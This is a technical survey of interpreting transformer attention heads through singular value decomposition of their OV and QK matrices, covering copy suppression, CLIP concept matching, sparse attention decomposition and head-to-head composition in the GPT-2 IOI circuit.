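This fits both explanations. They then replaced the false word in the prompt with the true one. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have made no difference here, but at $\alpha=10$ GPT-2 gave the right answer less than 70% of the time. Pythia 6.9B showed the same decline when they strengthened its fact-promoting heads. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general, so calling them factual recall heads would be misleading.

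Another comparison supports this. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the right answer. With $\alpha=10$, the model answered 71% of these correctly but only 23% of the others, where the answer had to come from its training. Once the heads had suppressed the false word, GPT-2 often took the answer from elsewhere in the prompt.

They also decomposed the OV matrices of several heads in Pythia 6.9B and read the resulting word lists. Head 20.18, which favours facts most strongly, has lists about places and languages, and it matters most for questions about those subjects. Other heads match their lists less well. Head 21.7 matters mainly for questions about organisations, but its lists are about food, clothing and hobbies. The lists for head 15.17, the strongest promoter of copied words, show little besides grammar, which is reasonable for a head that copies words on any subject.

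Head 24.5 shows the limits of the word lists most clearly. Its lists are about geography, and it promotes the false word when the answer is a place and the true word when the answer is a language. The lists identify the subject in both cases but do not show which answer the head will favour. Its average effect over all questions is close to zero, so a search based on the average would have missed it, even though it often has a large effect on individual questions.

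### Matching components to concepts in an image model

The methods so far translate a head's output into tokens, which is impossible for a model that doesn't predict words. CLIP, for example, converts images and text into vectors in a shared space, where a picture of a dog is near the phrase "a dog". *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) uses this space in place of a vocabulary. It decomposes the OV matrices in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder, where each layer has 16 heads and each head has 64 components. It then projects the write directions into the shared space and compares them with the vectors of phrases from ConceptNet, a large public database of concepts. The method needs no images, but it does depend on the phrase list and on CLIP's text encoder.

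Listing the phrases nearest to a write direction, as with GPT-2, can miss part of its meaning. If the direction represents a red apple and the database has only "red" and "apple", the nearest phrase captures only one of the two concepts. Gentile and colleagues therefore express each write direction as a sum of a few phrase vectors with positive weights. Their algorithm starts with the closest phrase, subtracts its contribution, and looks for a phrase that matches what remains. To avoid picking unrelated phrases that merely reduce the error, it gives phrases similar to those already chosen a bonus, whose size is set by a parameter $\lambda$.

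Each component is described by five phrases. For the first component of head 23.8, these are "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two others about red. The phrases for the first component of head 22.7 are about winter. Those for the first component of head 20.4 are "two girls", "comedy duos", "two credit cards" and similar phrases, so it appears to represent pairs of things, which a single nearest phrase would not have shown. The images whose internal vectors are closest to a component also generally fit its description.

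Even 50 phrases don't reproduce every direction exactly. Gentile and colleagues suspect that the remainder is noise or something that has no name in human language. When they replaced the last layer's write directions with the reconstructions made from phrases, the model classified images almost as well as before, so the remainder seems to matter little for those tasks. It could matter for others.

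The most convincing test uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which some birds appear against the wrong background, such as a land bird in front of water. CLIP tends to classify the bird by its background. Gentile and colleagues used a language model to pick out the components whose descriptions concern backgrounds, then set those components' singular values to zero.

| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
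|---|---|---|
| unedited | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| random components removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| whole background heads removed | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| background components removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Removing random components made the model slightly worse, so the descriptions must have identified the right ones. Removing those components worked only slightly better than removing whole heads, which suggests that the heads mostly contribute information about the background.

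The same kind of edit improved safety much less. After Gentile and colleagues removed components related to nudity and violence, unsafe text queries returned the safe image 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3%, compared with 46.3% for a model trained for safety. For unsafe image queries, the rate rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Either the relevant information is spread over many components, or much of it lies in the MLPs and earlier layers, which the edit didn't change.

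In the same study, further training on flowers, pets or birds hardly changed the write directions of the OV matrices. But when the difference between the old and new matrices was decomposed, most of its components matched the subject of the training, with phrases such as "alpine flowers" after training on flowers. This would have been easy to miss in a decomposition of the new matrix alone, because the change is small compared with what the head already did.

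## Reading what a head attends to from its query-key matrix

A head's QK matrix shows which tokens the head would attend to, while the OV matrix shows what it would write from them. The components of a QK matrix are harder to read as lists of words, because each one compares two tokens and writes nothing. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, note that earlier work had found readable singular vectors in OV matrices and MLPs but not in QK matrices. Instead, they run the model on a text, pick a pair of tokens, and look for the components that produced the head's attention score for that pair.

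### A score as a sum over components

An attention score is the sum of the contributions of the QK matrix's singular components. For receiving token $i$ and candidate token $j$, component $k$ contributes

$$c_k=\tfrac18\,\sigma_k\,(a_k\cdot x_i)(b_k\cdot x_j)$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are its query and key directions and $\sigma_k$ is its singular value. A component with a large singular value adds nothing if either token lacks its direction, and one with a small singular value can add a lot if both tokens contain plenty of theirs.

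Suppose a head has three components whose singular values, after the division by 8, are 5, 3 and 1. The receiving token's projections on the three query directions are 0.4, 0.5 and 2. Three candidate tokens, A, B and C, all have a projection of 0.5 on the first key direction. Their projections on the second key direction are 0.2, 0.6 and 0, respectively, and on the third they are 2, 0.5 and 0.

| | A | B | C |
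|---|---|---|---|
| singular value 5 | 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| singular value 3 | 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| singular value 1 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| score | 5.3 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| attention weight | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The weakest component contributes 4.0 of A's score of 5.3. Without it, the attention weights become 0.28, 0.51 and 0.21, so the head attends mostly to B. Removing the strongest component instead doesn't change the weights, because it adds 1.0 to every candidate's score.

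### Relative attention

The first component has no effect because softmax depends only on differences between scores. The ratio of two weights in a row is

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{il}}=e^{\,s_{ij}-s_{il}},$$

so a high score attracts attention only if the competing scores are lower. To explain why a head attends to a token, one therefore has to decompose the token's advantage over its competitors. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, introduced relative attention for this purpose. With $m$ candidate tokens, it is the token's score minus the mean score of the others:

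$$\tilde s_{ij}=s_{ij}-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l\neq j}s_{il}.$$

In the example, A's relative attention is 5.3 − (2.9 + 1.0)/2 = 3.35. The three components contribute 0, −0.15 and 3.5 to it. If every candidate contained five times as much of the first key direction, the first component would contribute 5 to each score, which is more than half of A's new score of 9.3. The attention weights and the relative attention would not change.

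Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into components, each found by replacing $x_j$ in the formula for $c_k$ with $x_j$ minus the mean of the other candidates. It is also positive whenever the token receives more than an equal share of attention, $1/m$. In that case $e^{s_{ij}}$ exceeds the average of the exponentials in the row, which is at least the exponential of the average score, so the token's score must be above average. However, a token with positive relative attention can still receive less than an equal share. With scores of 1, 3 and −3, the first token has a relative attention of 1 but receives only 12% of the attention.

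The measure can mislead because it counts all competing tokens equally, whereas those already far behind have almost no effect on the softmax. If three tokens score 5, 2 and −5, a component that lowers the last score to −10 raises the first token's relative attention by 2.5 but its attention weight by less than 0.0001. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) therefore measure each contribution's effect on the actual attention weight when they trace which parts of a model made a head attend somewhere. They report that the linear measure had added spurious parts to their earlier traces.

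### A few components for each pair of tokens

Franco and Crovella proposed in 2024 that a head's score for a particular pair of tokens usually comes from a small number of its components. They call this sparse decomposition, and later papers call it sparse attention decomposition. Sparse decomposition doesn't require the QK matrix to have only a few large singular values. All 64 components could be equally strong, with each pair of tokens activating a different two or three.

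They tested it on GPT-2 small with 256 IOI sentences. To include the model's query and key biases, they appended a 1 to every residual-stream vector and enlarged the QK matrix by one row and one column. The enlarged matrix gives the exact attention score and still has rank at most 64.

The noise is the largest set of contributions whose sum is zero or less, and the signal is the rest. Suppose the contributions are 4, 2, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.5. The five smallest add up to −0.3, and including the 2 would make the sum positive, so the signal consists of the 4 and the 2. These add up to 6, slightly more than the full score of 5.7. In GPT-2 small, the signal usually has 20 components or fewer, and often two or three. The study covered only cases in which a head gives more than half of its attention to a single token other than the first, so the result doesn't apply to heads that spread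 their attention widely.

### Why singular vectors might match features

If two components produce a score, their directions may not be features, which are properties of the text that the model represents as directions in the residual stream. SVD is a purely algebraic operation, so there is no obvious reason for its directions to match anything meaningful. Its directions are also perpendicular, whereas a model with more features than dimensions can't make all its features perpendicular. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) looked for conditions under which singular vectors would still match features, using a toy model in which both are visible.

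The model has $N$ features, each a vector $w_n$ of $D$ numbers. For every token, each feature is present with a fixed probability (0.52 in the standard setting) and, if present, gets a random strength $f_n$ between 0 and 1. The token's vector is the sum of the features times their strengths, $x=Wf$, where the columns of $W$ are the features. Training adjusts the features and the attention head together to reduce

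$$L=\underbrace{\big\|f-\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x+b)\big\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\text{cross-entropy}\big(A^{\text{target}},A\big)}_{\text{attention}} .$$

The first loss is lower when features are easy to tell apart, since the model has to recover their strengths from the token's vector. (ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.) The second compares the head's attention with a target that the researcher sets through a table $T$. When feature $n$ is in the receiving token and feature $p$ is in the candidate, $T_{np}$ times both features' strengths is added to the target score.

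The first runs have 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without the attention head, the features settle into ten pairs of opposite directions. This works because a feature's opposite produces a negative number, which ReLU sets to zero. Franco and colleagues then added a head that should attend when feature 0 is in the receiving token and feature 1 is in the candidate. After training, the QK matrix has a single large singular value, whose query direction matches feature 0 and whose key direction matches feature 1. These two features are also now perpendicular to all the others, which share the remaining eight dimensions.

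#### What the theorems establish

The main theorem describes the best possible head when only one pair of features matters. Let $g_1,\dots,g_N$ be the features that can occur in receiving tokens and $h_1,\dots,h_N$ those in candidate tokens, with $g_1$ and $h_1$ as the pair of interest. Let $C_g=\sum_n g_n g_n^\top$ and $C_h=\sum_n h_n h_n^\top$, which record how the features are spread over the space. The QK matrix that minimises the attention loss is then, for some positive number $\alpha$,

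$$\alpha\,(C_g^{-1}g_1)(C_h^{-1}h_1)^\top .$$

This query-key matrix has rank one, so it has a single component. The query direction is proportional to $C_g^{-1}g_1$ and the key direction to $C_h^{-1}h_1$. These are called "covariance-whitened" features because multiplying by the inverse matrix corrects for directions in which features are concentrated. If the features are evenly spread, $C_g$ and $C_h$ are multiples of the identity matrix, and the singular vectors match the feature directions exactly.

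A two-dimensional example shows what whitening does. Let the query-side features be $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(0.6,0.8)$. Then

$$C_g=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_g^{-1}g_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The query direction is perpendicular to $g_2$, so that feature has no effect on the head, but it is 37 degrees away from $g_1$. It is the best direction for *detecting* $g_1$, but the model represents $g_1$ with a different direction. Finding that direction requires multiplying the singular vector by $C_g$, which means knowing how the features are spread.

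The proof also assumes that the target attention comes from a "teacher" head whose QK matrix already has the rank-one form above. It shows that a head trained to imitate the teacher must end up with the same matrix. This rules out other QK matrices that would produce the same attention. When there are more features than dimensions, however, the teacher generally only approximates the rule "attend if and only if both features are present". It matches the rule exactly if the two features are perpendicular to all the others, as they were in the toy model after training.

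Two further theorems cover approximate alignment and the perpendicular arrangement. The first assumes that $C_g$ is a multiple of $I+E$ and bounds the angle between feature and singular vector in terms of the size of $E$, which measures how unevenly the features are spread. If both sides are equally uneven, the bound is informative only when this size is below about 0.11. The other theorem holds the QK matrix fixed and lets a second pair of features move. If overlap between features is penalized and the attention target can be met equally well without overlap, the second key-side feature ends up perpendicular to the first.

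#### Several pairs of features

The largest run had 100 features in 50 dimensions, with 20 pairs for the head to attend to. The target strengths declined from 26 for the first pair to 7 for the last. All 40 features in these pairs matched singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the target strengths.

In a smaller run with four pairs, the first query direction settled into alignment with its feature at around step 1,500 of 10,000. The second kept moving until about step 4,000, and then its feature moved abruptly as well. Franco and colleagues interpret this as the two losses alternating, with the strongest unmatched pair capturing a component and reconstruction then pushing its features away from those already matched. The alignment held with 10 to 30 features in 10 dimensions, head dimensions from 4 to 10, and weights $\lambda$ that differed by a factor of 100. It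 failed when features were so rare that a given pair hardly ever occurred in the training data.

The declining strengths probably help, because equal targets could give the components equal singular values, which would make the individual singular vectors arbitrary. The runs with several pairs all used different strengths, so they don't show what happens when a head has several equally important uses.

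#### Uneven or too numerous features

Features in real models are spread very unevenly. Franco and colleagues estimated how uneven they are in GPT-2 small using the directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The size of $E$ ranged from 10 to 55 depending on the layer, roughly a hundred or more times the size at which the theorem on approximate alignment stops being informative.

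They therefore tested uneven features in the toy model by freezing the features, stretching them along a random direction, and training only the head. The mean cosine between each feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75, even near the highest value found in GPT-2. This is a weaker result than it first appears, because a random direction in ten dimensions has an average best match of about 0.6 with ten perpendicular vectors. Multiplying the singular vectors by $C_g$ to undo the whitening improved the match considerably, as the main theorem predicts.

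A head may also match more pairs of features than it has dimensions. With a head dimension of 5 and up to ten pairs, each of the strongest pairs kept its own component, and the weakest all shared the last one. A head can't distinguish pairs that share a component, and it may respond to a query feature from one pair together with a key feature from another. In a real head, the components with the smallest singular values might therefore be mixtures with no single meaning.

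### Evidence from Pythia and GPT-2

In a real model nobody knows the features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested the alignment indirectly. If features match singular vectors and a pair of tokens contains only a few features that matter to the head, only a few components should contribute to relative attention. In the toy model this happened when such features were present, but the contributions were spread over many components when they were absent.

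For a real model they used Pythia-160M, whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They gave it one IOI sentence, in which Simon decides to give a basketball to Andrew, and examined twelve heads that earlier work had identified as part of the circuit. These are one previous-token head, three induction heads, four name movers, three inhibition heads and a copy-suppression head. If $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are the contributions of the components to relative attention, they measure sparsity by

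$$S=\frac{\left(\frac1n\sum_k|v_k|\right)^2}{\frac1n\sum_k v_k^2},$$

which is 1 if all contributions are equally large and $1/n$ if only one is non-zero. Averaged over the twelve heads, $S$ fell during training in much the same way as in the toy model. Not every head became strongly sparse.

A few very large singular values could make any decomposition look sparse, because the other components would be negligible. Franco and colleagues tested this explanation by randomly rotating the query and key directions while leaving the singular values, and therefore the rank, unchanged. The rotated directions are unrelated to what the model learned. The decomposition became less sparse after rotation and the decline in $S$ during training disappeared, so the singular values alone do not explain the sparsity. In several heads, the largest contributions even came from the components with the smallest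 singular values.

The rotation test shows that the learned directions matter. It doesn't show that singular vectors are the best way to describe them, because rotating the directions produces a different QK matrix. A stricter comparison would keep the matrix and split it into 64 pieces another way, for example by using the corresponding rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

The second measure counts the smallest number of components whose contributions add up to at least the full relative attention. In Pythia, the count was typically between 1 and 4 at the end of training. It was also usually low in GPT-2 small over 128 IOI sentences, though it varied by head. This count can exaggerate sparsity when contributions cancel. With contributions of 3, 3, 3, −4 and −4, the total is 1, so a single component is enough, yet all five are about equally large and $S$ is 0.98. Franco and colleagues applied the rotation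 test to $S$ but not to the count, so $S$ is the stronger evidence.

Even a sparse decomposition doesn't prove that the components are features. Franco and colleagues mention that some singular vectors might align with directions common to many features. There is also some tension between the toy model, where the important features take the largest singular values and the remaining features share the smallest, and Pythia, where the components with the smallest singular values often contribute most. The two may be compatible, because a feature that is very strong in the residual stream needs little amplification. But the toy model still gives the most reason to doubt the meaning of components with the smallest singular values.

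Franco, Rohr and colleagues tested automatically whether the singular directions have meanings that can be described briefly. They measured what each earlier part of the model (a head, an MLP or the embedding) contributes along one direction, and kept the contributions that made a head attend to a token. A language model proposed a short description of each contribution from texts where it was strong, and a language model acting as judge checked the description against strong and random examples. The description fitted the strong examples significantly better than the random ones for 63% of the contributions in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This criterion is lenient, because a vague description can still beat chance. The judge's median accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.70, compared with 0.76 for features from sparse autoencoders.

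### Rotary position encoding

Rotary position embedding gives a head a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens, so the singular vectors also change with distance. Suppose a pair of features lies within one of the two-dimensional planes that the embedding rotates, with query and key pointing the same way at distance zero. At distance $\Delta$, the pair's contribution to the attention score is multiplied by $\cos(\omega\Delta)$, where $\omega$ is the plane's rotation per token in radians. If $\omega=1$, the factor is 0.54 for the previous token, −0.42 two tokens back and −0.99 three tokens back, so a match that raises the score at the previous token would lower it at the two tokens before that. If $\omega=0.025$, the factor is still 0.93 at a distance of 15.

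Franco and colleagues added rotary embedding to their toy model, with five planes whose angles ranged from 1 to 0.025 and a context of 16 tokens. Three pairs of features had targets that did not depend on position, and one had a target that varied with distance as $\cos(0.398\,\Delta)$, matching the second plane. Training placed the three position-independent pairs in the slower planes and the other pair in the second plane. All four pairs aligned with singular vectors of the plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which is the matrix for distance zero. The position-dependent pair was a favourable case because its target was largest at distance zero. A pair that matters only when tokens are some distance apart could have no effect at distance zero, in which case it would not appear as a pair in the plain product.

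One way to keep a single matrix is to move the rotation into the token vectors. Let $R_i$ be the rotation for position $i$ and $W^{+}$ the pseudoinverse of a matrix, which here satisfies $WW^{+}=I$. In this report's notation, the construction in *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* replaces the two token vectors by

$$\hat x_i=W_Q^{+}R_iW_Q\,x_i,\qquad \hat x_j=W_K^{+}R_jW_K\,x_j .$$

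Then $\hat x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\hat x_j$ equals the rotated product exactly, and each head needs only one decomposition. Adding $W_Q^{+}b_Q$ to one vector and $W_K^{+}b_K$ to the other accounts for biases. The method requires numerically stable pseudoinverses, which GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B had. But the vectors now depend on position. A feature in the residual stream projects differently onto the same singular vector at positions 5 and 50, so a description of the component may be right at one distance and wrong at another.

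### Similar and dissimilar tokens in vision transformers

A QK component can also be informative without anyone naming its features, because its two directions can be compared with each other. If they point the same way, tokens that contain the feature attend to other tokens that contain it. If they are perpendicular, tokens with one feature attend to tokens with an unrelated one. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, used this to study 16 image models, in which the tokens are patches of a picture. For each head they computed the average cosine between query and key directions, weighted by singular value:

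$$\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k\,(a_k\cdot b_k)}{\sum_k\sigma_k}.$$

The arbitrary signs of singular vectors don't affect the result, since flipping both vectors in a pair leaves their cosine unchanged. The numerator is the sum of the QK matrix's diagonal entries, so the measure is similar to the copying score for OV matrices.

In most of the models, the average was high in the early layers and fell in later ones, in some cases to zero in the middle layers. Pan and colleagues conclude that early layers mostly group similar patches, and that later layers collect context from dissimilar patches. They found the same trend in attention patterns on 2,001 pictures of several similar objects and one odd one out. Early layers attended mostly within the same kind of object, and later layers increasingly attended to the background and to other objects.

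In several models, however, attention to similar patches rose again in the last layers. These included SimMIM, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and models from the DINO and DeiT families. In SimMIM, the rise disappeared after further training on classification, which suggests that it depends on the training objective.

Pan and colleagues coloured each picture by how strongly its patches matched a component's query and key directions. Many components were interpretable, including some that connect related objects, parts of one object, or foreground and background. For their average, they assumed that components with large singular values matter most, which would be a poor assumption for the heads in Pythia but may be more reasonable for image classifiers. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) measured how much each component contributes to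 the interaction between patches, and found that a few components with the largest singular values dominated in a vision transformer trained on labelled pictures.

### How much of the available rank real inputs use

A head might use two components for one pair of tokens and still need all 64 over many texts. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, estimated how many it needs by removing components and measuring the model's performance. They score each component by

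$$I_k=\sigma_k\sqrt{v_k^{\text{query}}\,v_k^{\text{key}}},$$

where $v_k^{\text{query}}$ is the variance of the tokens' projections on the query direction, and $v_k^{\text{key}}$ the variance of those on the key direction. They compute the variance within each text and average it over a sample of texts. For each head they then keep the smallest set of components that holds a chosen share of the total importance.

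The importance score should include key-side variance, because a component that adds the same amount to every candidate's attention score doesn't change the softmax output. Including query-side variance is harder to justify. Suppose every receiving token has a projection of 2 on the query direction, while the first token has a projection of 3 on the key direction and all others have 0. The component then adds $6\sigma_k$ to every attention score for the first token (before the division by 8), which could create a strong attention sink, but its importance is zero because the query side doesn't vary. Ranking components by this importance score may therefore discard those that direct every token's attention to the same target.

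Sanyal and colleagues tested how many components can be removed from RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT with 64 components per head. They removed components in its last four layers and evaluated it on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset for finding answers in a passage of text, on which the unedited model has an F1 score of 83.01.

| Share of importance kept | Average components kept (of 64) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
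| 90% | 49 | 83.24 |
| 80% | 38 | 83.09 |
| 70% | 29 | 82.85 |

More than half of the components in these layers could therefore be removed with almost no loss. The same 70% setting in layers 4 to 7 reduced the F1 score to about 52, so the result doesn't extend to the whole model. The result is consistent with the finding that 1 to 4 components are enough for one pair of tokens, since different pairs can use different components.

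Singular values alone were a poor guide to which components to keep. On NewsQA, another question-answering dataset, ranking by singular value in layers 4 to 7 kept about ten more components per head than ranking by importance score, but the F1 score was 20.7 rather than 59.8. The unedited model scored 70.8. In the image classifier ViT-B, the results of the two rankings differed by less than one percentage point.

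Sanyal and colleagues also claim that their method predicts which layers can lose components safely. In question answering, removing components from the layers they flagged lowered F1 by at most 1.75 points, while removing them from other layers lowered it by up to 50. But the main text gives no explicit rule for flagging a layer. In ViT-B, they flagged layers 6 to 8, where removing components saved 0.76% of the model's computation. The same setting saved 2.47% in layers 0 to 2, which they didn't flag. The importance score had discarded more components there, so it can't have been the only basis for the choice.

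The method is less well justified for models with rotary embedding. Sanyal and colleagues decompose the plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ and argue that this is enough because rotation happens after the head has read its input and can't make it read new directions. That supports using the plain product to find the input space a head reads. However, their formulas for the edited query and key matrices also change the basis inside the head. Rotary embedding rotates the planes in that basis at different rates, so the scores would change at non-zero distances even if the edit kept every component. In Llama-2-7B, the edit raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 5.47 to 5.58 when applied to layers 8 to 11, and to 8.11 when applied to layers 4 to 7. Unless their code restores the original basis, some of the damage in layers 4 to 7 may come from disturbed position information rather than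 the missing components.

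## Finding which heads pass information to each other

A QK matrix shows which directions a head compares, but those directions carry information only if an earlier part of the model wrote it there. A head's role therefore depends partly on which heads feed it and which heads it feeds. For example, the inhibition heads of GPT-2 small matter in the IOI task because their output changes the queries of the name movers, an effect that the inhibition heads' own attention patterns don't show.

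### Query, key and value composition

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head can influence a later one through the residual stream. In *query composition*, the earlier head writes to the token that the later head attends from, which changes the later head's query. In *key composition*, it writes to a token that the later head could attend to, which changes that token's key. Both affect where the later head attends. In *value composition*, the earlier head writes to a token that the later head attends to, which changes what the later head copies from it.

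GPT-2 small has known examples of query, key and value composition. Inhibition heads act on name movers through query composition, and duplicate-token head 3.0 feeds inhibition head 7.9 through value composition. Induction heads rely on key composition. A previous-token head records at each position which token came before it, so when "John" occurs again, the induction head can match it with the key of the token that followed the first "John".

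To measure how strongly two heads are connected, Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score. If $A$ is the OV matrix of the earlier head and $B$ a matrix of the later head, the score is

$$\text{CS}(B,A)=\frac{\lVert BA\rVert}{\lVert B\rVert\,\lVert A\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For value composition, $B$ is the later head's OV matrix. For key composition it is the QK matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$, and for query composition the transpose of that matrix, because the earlier head's output then enters on the query side. The score is 0 if the later head can't read anything that the earlier head writes.

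Singular value decomposition makes it easier to see what the score measures. Let $\sigma_l$ and $u_l$ be the singular values and write directions of $A$, and let $\tau_k$ and $r_k$ be the singular values and input directions of $B$. Then

$$\text{CS}(B,A)^2=\frac{\sum_{k,l}\tau_k^2\,\sigma_l^2\,(r_k\cdot u_l)^2}{\sum_k\tau_k^2\;\sum_l\sigma_l^2}.$$

This is a weighted average of the squared cosines between every direction the earlier head writes and every direction the later head reads. Pairs of directions with large singular values get most of the weight.

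### Why the score is noisy

The composition score works reasonably well in toy models, but in GPT-2 small Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads known to interact don't reliably score higher than random pairs. This may be because a single matching pair of directions barely raises the score. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/768, so two unrelated heads score about $\sqrt{1/768}=0.036$. Suppose each head has 64 equally strong components, and one write direction of the earlier head coincides exactly with one input direction of the later head. The earlier head can then pass information directly to the later one, but the match is only one of 4,096 pairs of directions, so the score rises only to about 0.039. Other differences between heads can easily hide an increase that small.

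Merullo and colleagues therefore replace one head's whole matrix with just one of its singular components. In the example, the component that writes to the shared direction scores 0.125 against the later head, while the other components still score about 0.036.

### Single components as channels

In GPT-2 small, a few components stand out just as clearly. The composition score between component 8.6.2 of inhibition head 8.6 and name mover head 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average for the components of head 8.6. Each of the other inhibition heads also has one dominant component, and head 3.0 passes information to the inhibition heads mainly through two components, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. On random tokens with some duplicates inserted, the directions of these two components separate repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

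To test whether the components affect the model's behavior, Merullo and colleagues deleted them one at a time and measured head 9.9's inhibition score on IOI sentences. This score is the head's attention to the right name ("Mary") minus its attention to the first occurrence of the wrong one ("John"), so it runs from −1 to 1. Deleting the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, but made little difference for head 7.3. These are large effects for one of 64 components in one of four heads.

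In the reverse experiment, keeping only the best-composing component of each inhibition head reduced the average inhibition score from 0.7 to 0.3, so a handful of components preserved almost half of the effect. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value in each head reduced the score to 0.04, so a search that started with the strongest components would have missed the channel.

#### Switching the name that the model avoids

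Merullo and colleagues also replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the write direction of component 8.10.1 in 200 IOI sentences, half with the right name first and half with it second. Scaling the vector in one direction made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and scaling it in the other direction made head 9.9 avoid the second, regardless of which name was right. Random heads and other components didn't have this effect. The vector came from the weights and contained no information about the names in the sentence, so the component must convey relative position. Its signal is closer to "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second" than to "inhibits repeated names", which describes the result in the IOI task.

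Makelov and colleagues (2024) warned that such interventions can mislead, because changing a direction may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. To address this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the values along the inhibition directions between pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers. The swap reduced the model's average preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits, by 97.5%, and made the model choose the other name in 35% of cases. A baseline reported by Makelov and colleagues gave −8% and 0%, while a direction they had optimised for the task gave 111.5% and 45.1%. The inhibition directions therefore achieve most of the optimised direction's effect, although swapping them usually doesn't reverse the answer.

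#### Where the method fails

Merullo and colleagues tested key composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, and no component stood out. They don't explain why. A plausible reason is that an induction head has to compare the identities of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which probably takes many directions, whereas "first or second name" can be encoded along one.

They also couldn't score query and key composition in models with rotary position embedding, where a head has no single QK matrix.

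#### How much of the circuit the weights reveal

Merullo and colleagues tried to recover the IOI circuit without running the model. Starting from component 7.9.6, they looked for earlier heads that feed it and later heads that it feeds. Many heads from the known circuit stood out, and much more clearly than with the undecomposed score. They report recovering almost the full circuit in the main text but only a large part of it in the appendix, and they don't give the share of heads found or the number of false positives in either place. The search also started from a component they already knew was important, so the result is better evidence that the weights contain the connections than that someone could have discovered the circuit from the weights alone.

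The search also found connections that nobody had described. For example, the component with the strongest composition score with head 9.9 is 8.3.0, which belongs to head 8.3 rather than to an inhibition head. Removing it hardly changed the inhibition score. On ordinary text, head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave the noun about 35% of its attention if the noun suited the verb and about 5% if it didn't. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the head directs name movers to relevant words, but adding its signal only raised head 9.9's attention to those words from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied between examples. A high composition score means that one head can influence another, but not that it does so on a given text, and it doesn't show what the influence is for.

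#### Recalling items from a list

If the inhibition heads signal position, they might be useful for more than choosing between two names. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a task they call Laundry List. Each prompt lists $N$ objects to buy, then names all but one in shuffled order, and the model has to supply the missing object. The dataset has 250 prompts for each $N$ from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small does worse as the list grows and is biased towards the last object.

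Changing one component was no longer enough, because it moved head 9.9's attention only to the first or last object. So the researchers varied three components together, one from each of three inhibition heads (the third is printed in the paper as 8.6.10, presumably a mistake for 8.10.1), and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to at each point in the resulting three-dimensional space. The space divided into regions, one for each position in the list. As the list grew, the regions for the middle objects shrank, and at around nine or ten objects they began to break up.

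They then set the three components to values from the region for the right answer. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy with four. This shows that head 9.9 can retrieve more objects than it normally does if it receives the right signal, so part of the model's difficulty is producing that signal. The intervention isn't a practical way to improve the model, because it requires knowing the position of the answer in advance.

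### Tracing connections from a single run

A composition score is the same for every text, but the components that a head uses are not. Franco and Crovella found in 2024 that inhibition head 8.6 consistently uses about six QK components when it attends strongly to a token in IOI sentences, and an entirely different set when it doesn't. They therefore trace connections for a particular prompt, using the sparse decomposition of attention scores. The procedure needs only one run of the model:

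1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens where the head gives more than half of its attention to one token other than the first.
2. Find the signal, the few QK components that account for the attention score.
3. For every earlier head, measure how much it wrote along the query directions of those components at the receiving token, and along their key directions at the attended token.
4. At each of the two tokens, keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total.
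5. Repeat the procedure for each of these heads, provided that it too attends mainly to one token.

For an earlier head that added the vector $o$ to the receiving token, the contribution in step 3 is

$$c=\sum_{k\in S}\sqrt{\sigma_k}\;(a_k\cdot o),$$

where $S$ is the set of components kept and $a_k$ their query directions. At the attended token, the key directions $b_k$ take the place of $a_k$. Since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, they first turn each $a_k$ so that its dot product with the receiving token is positive. They also scale $o$ by the same factor that layer normalisation applies to the token.

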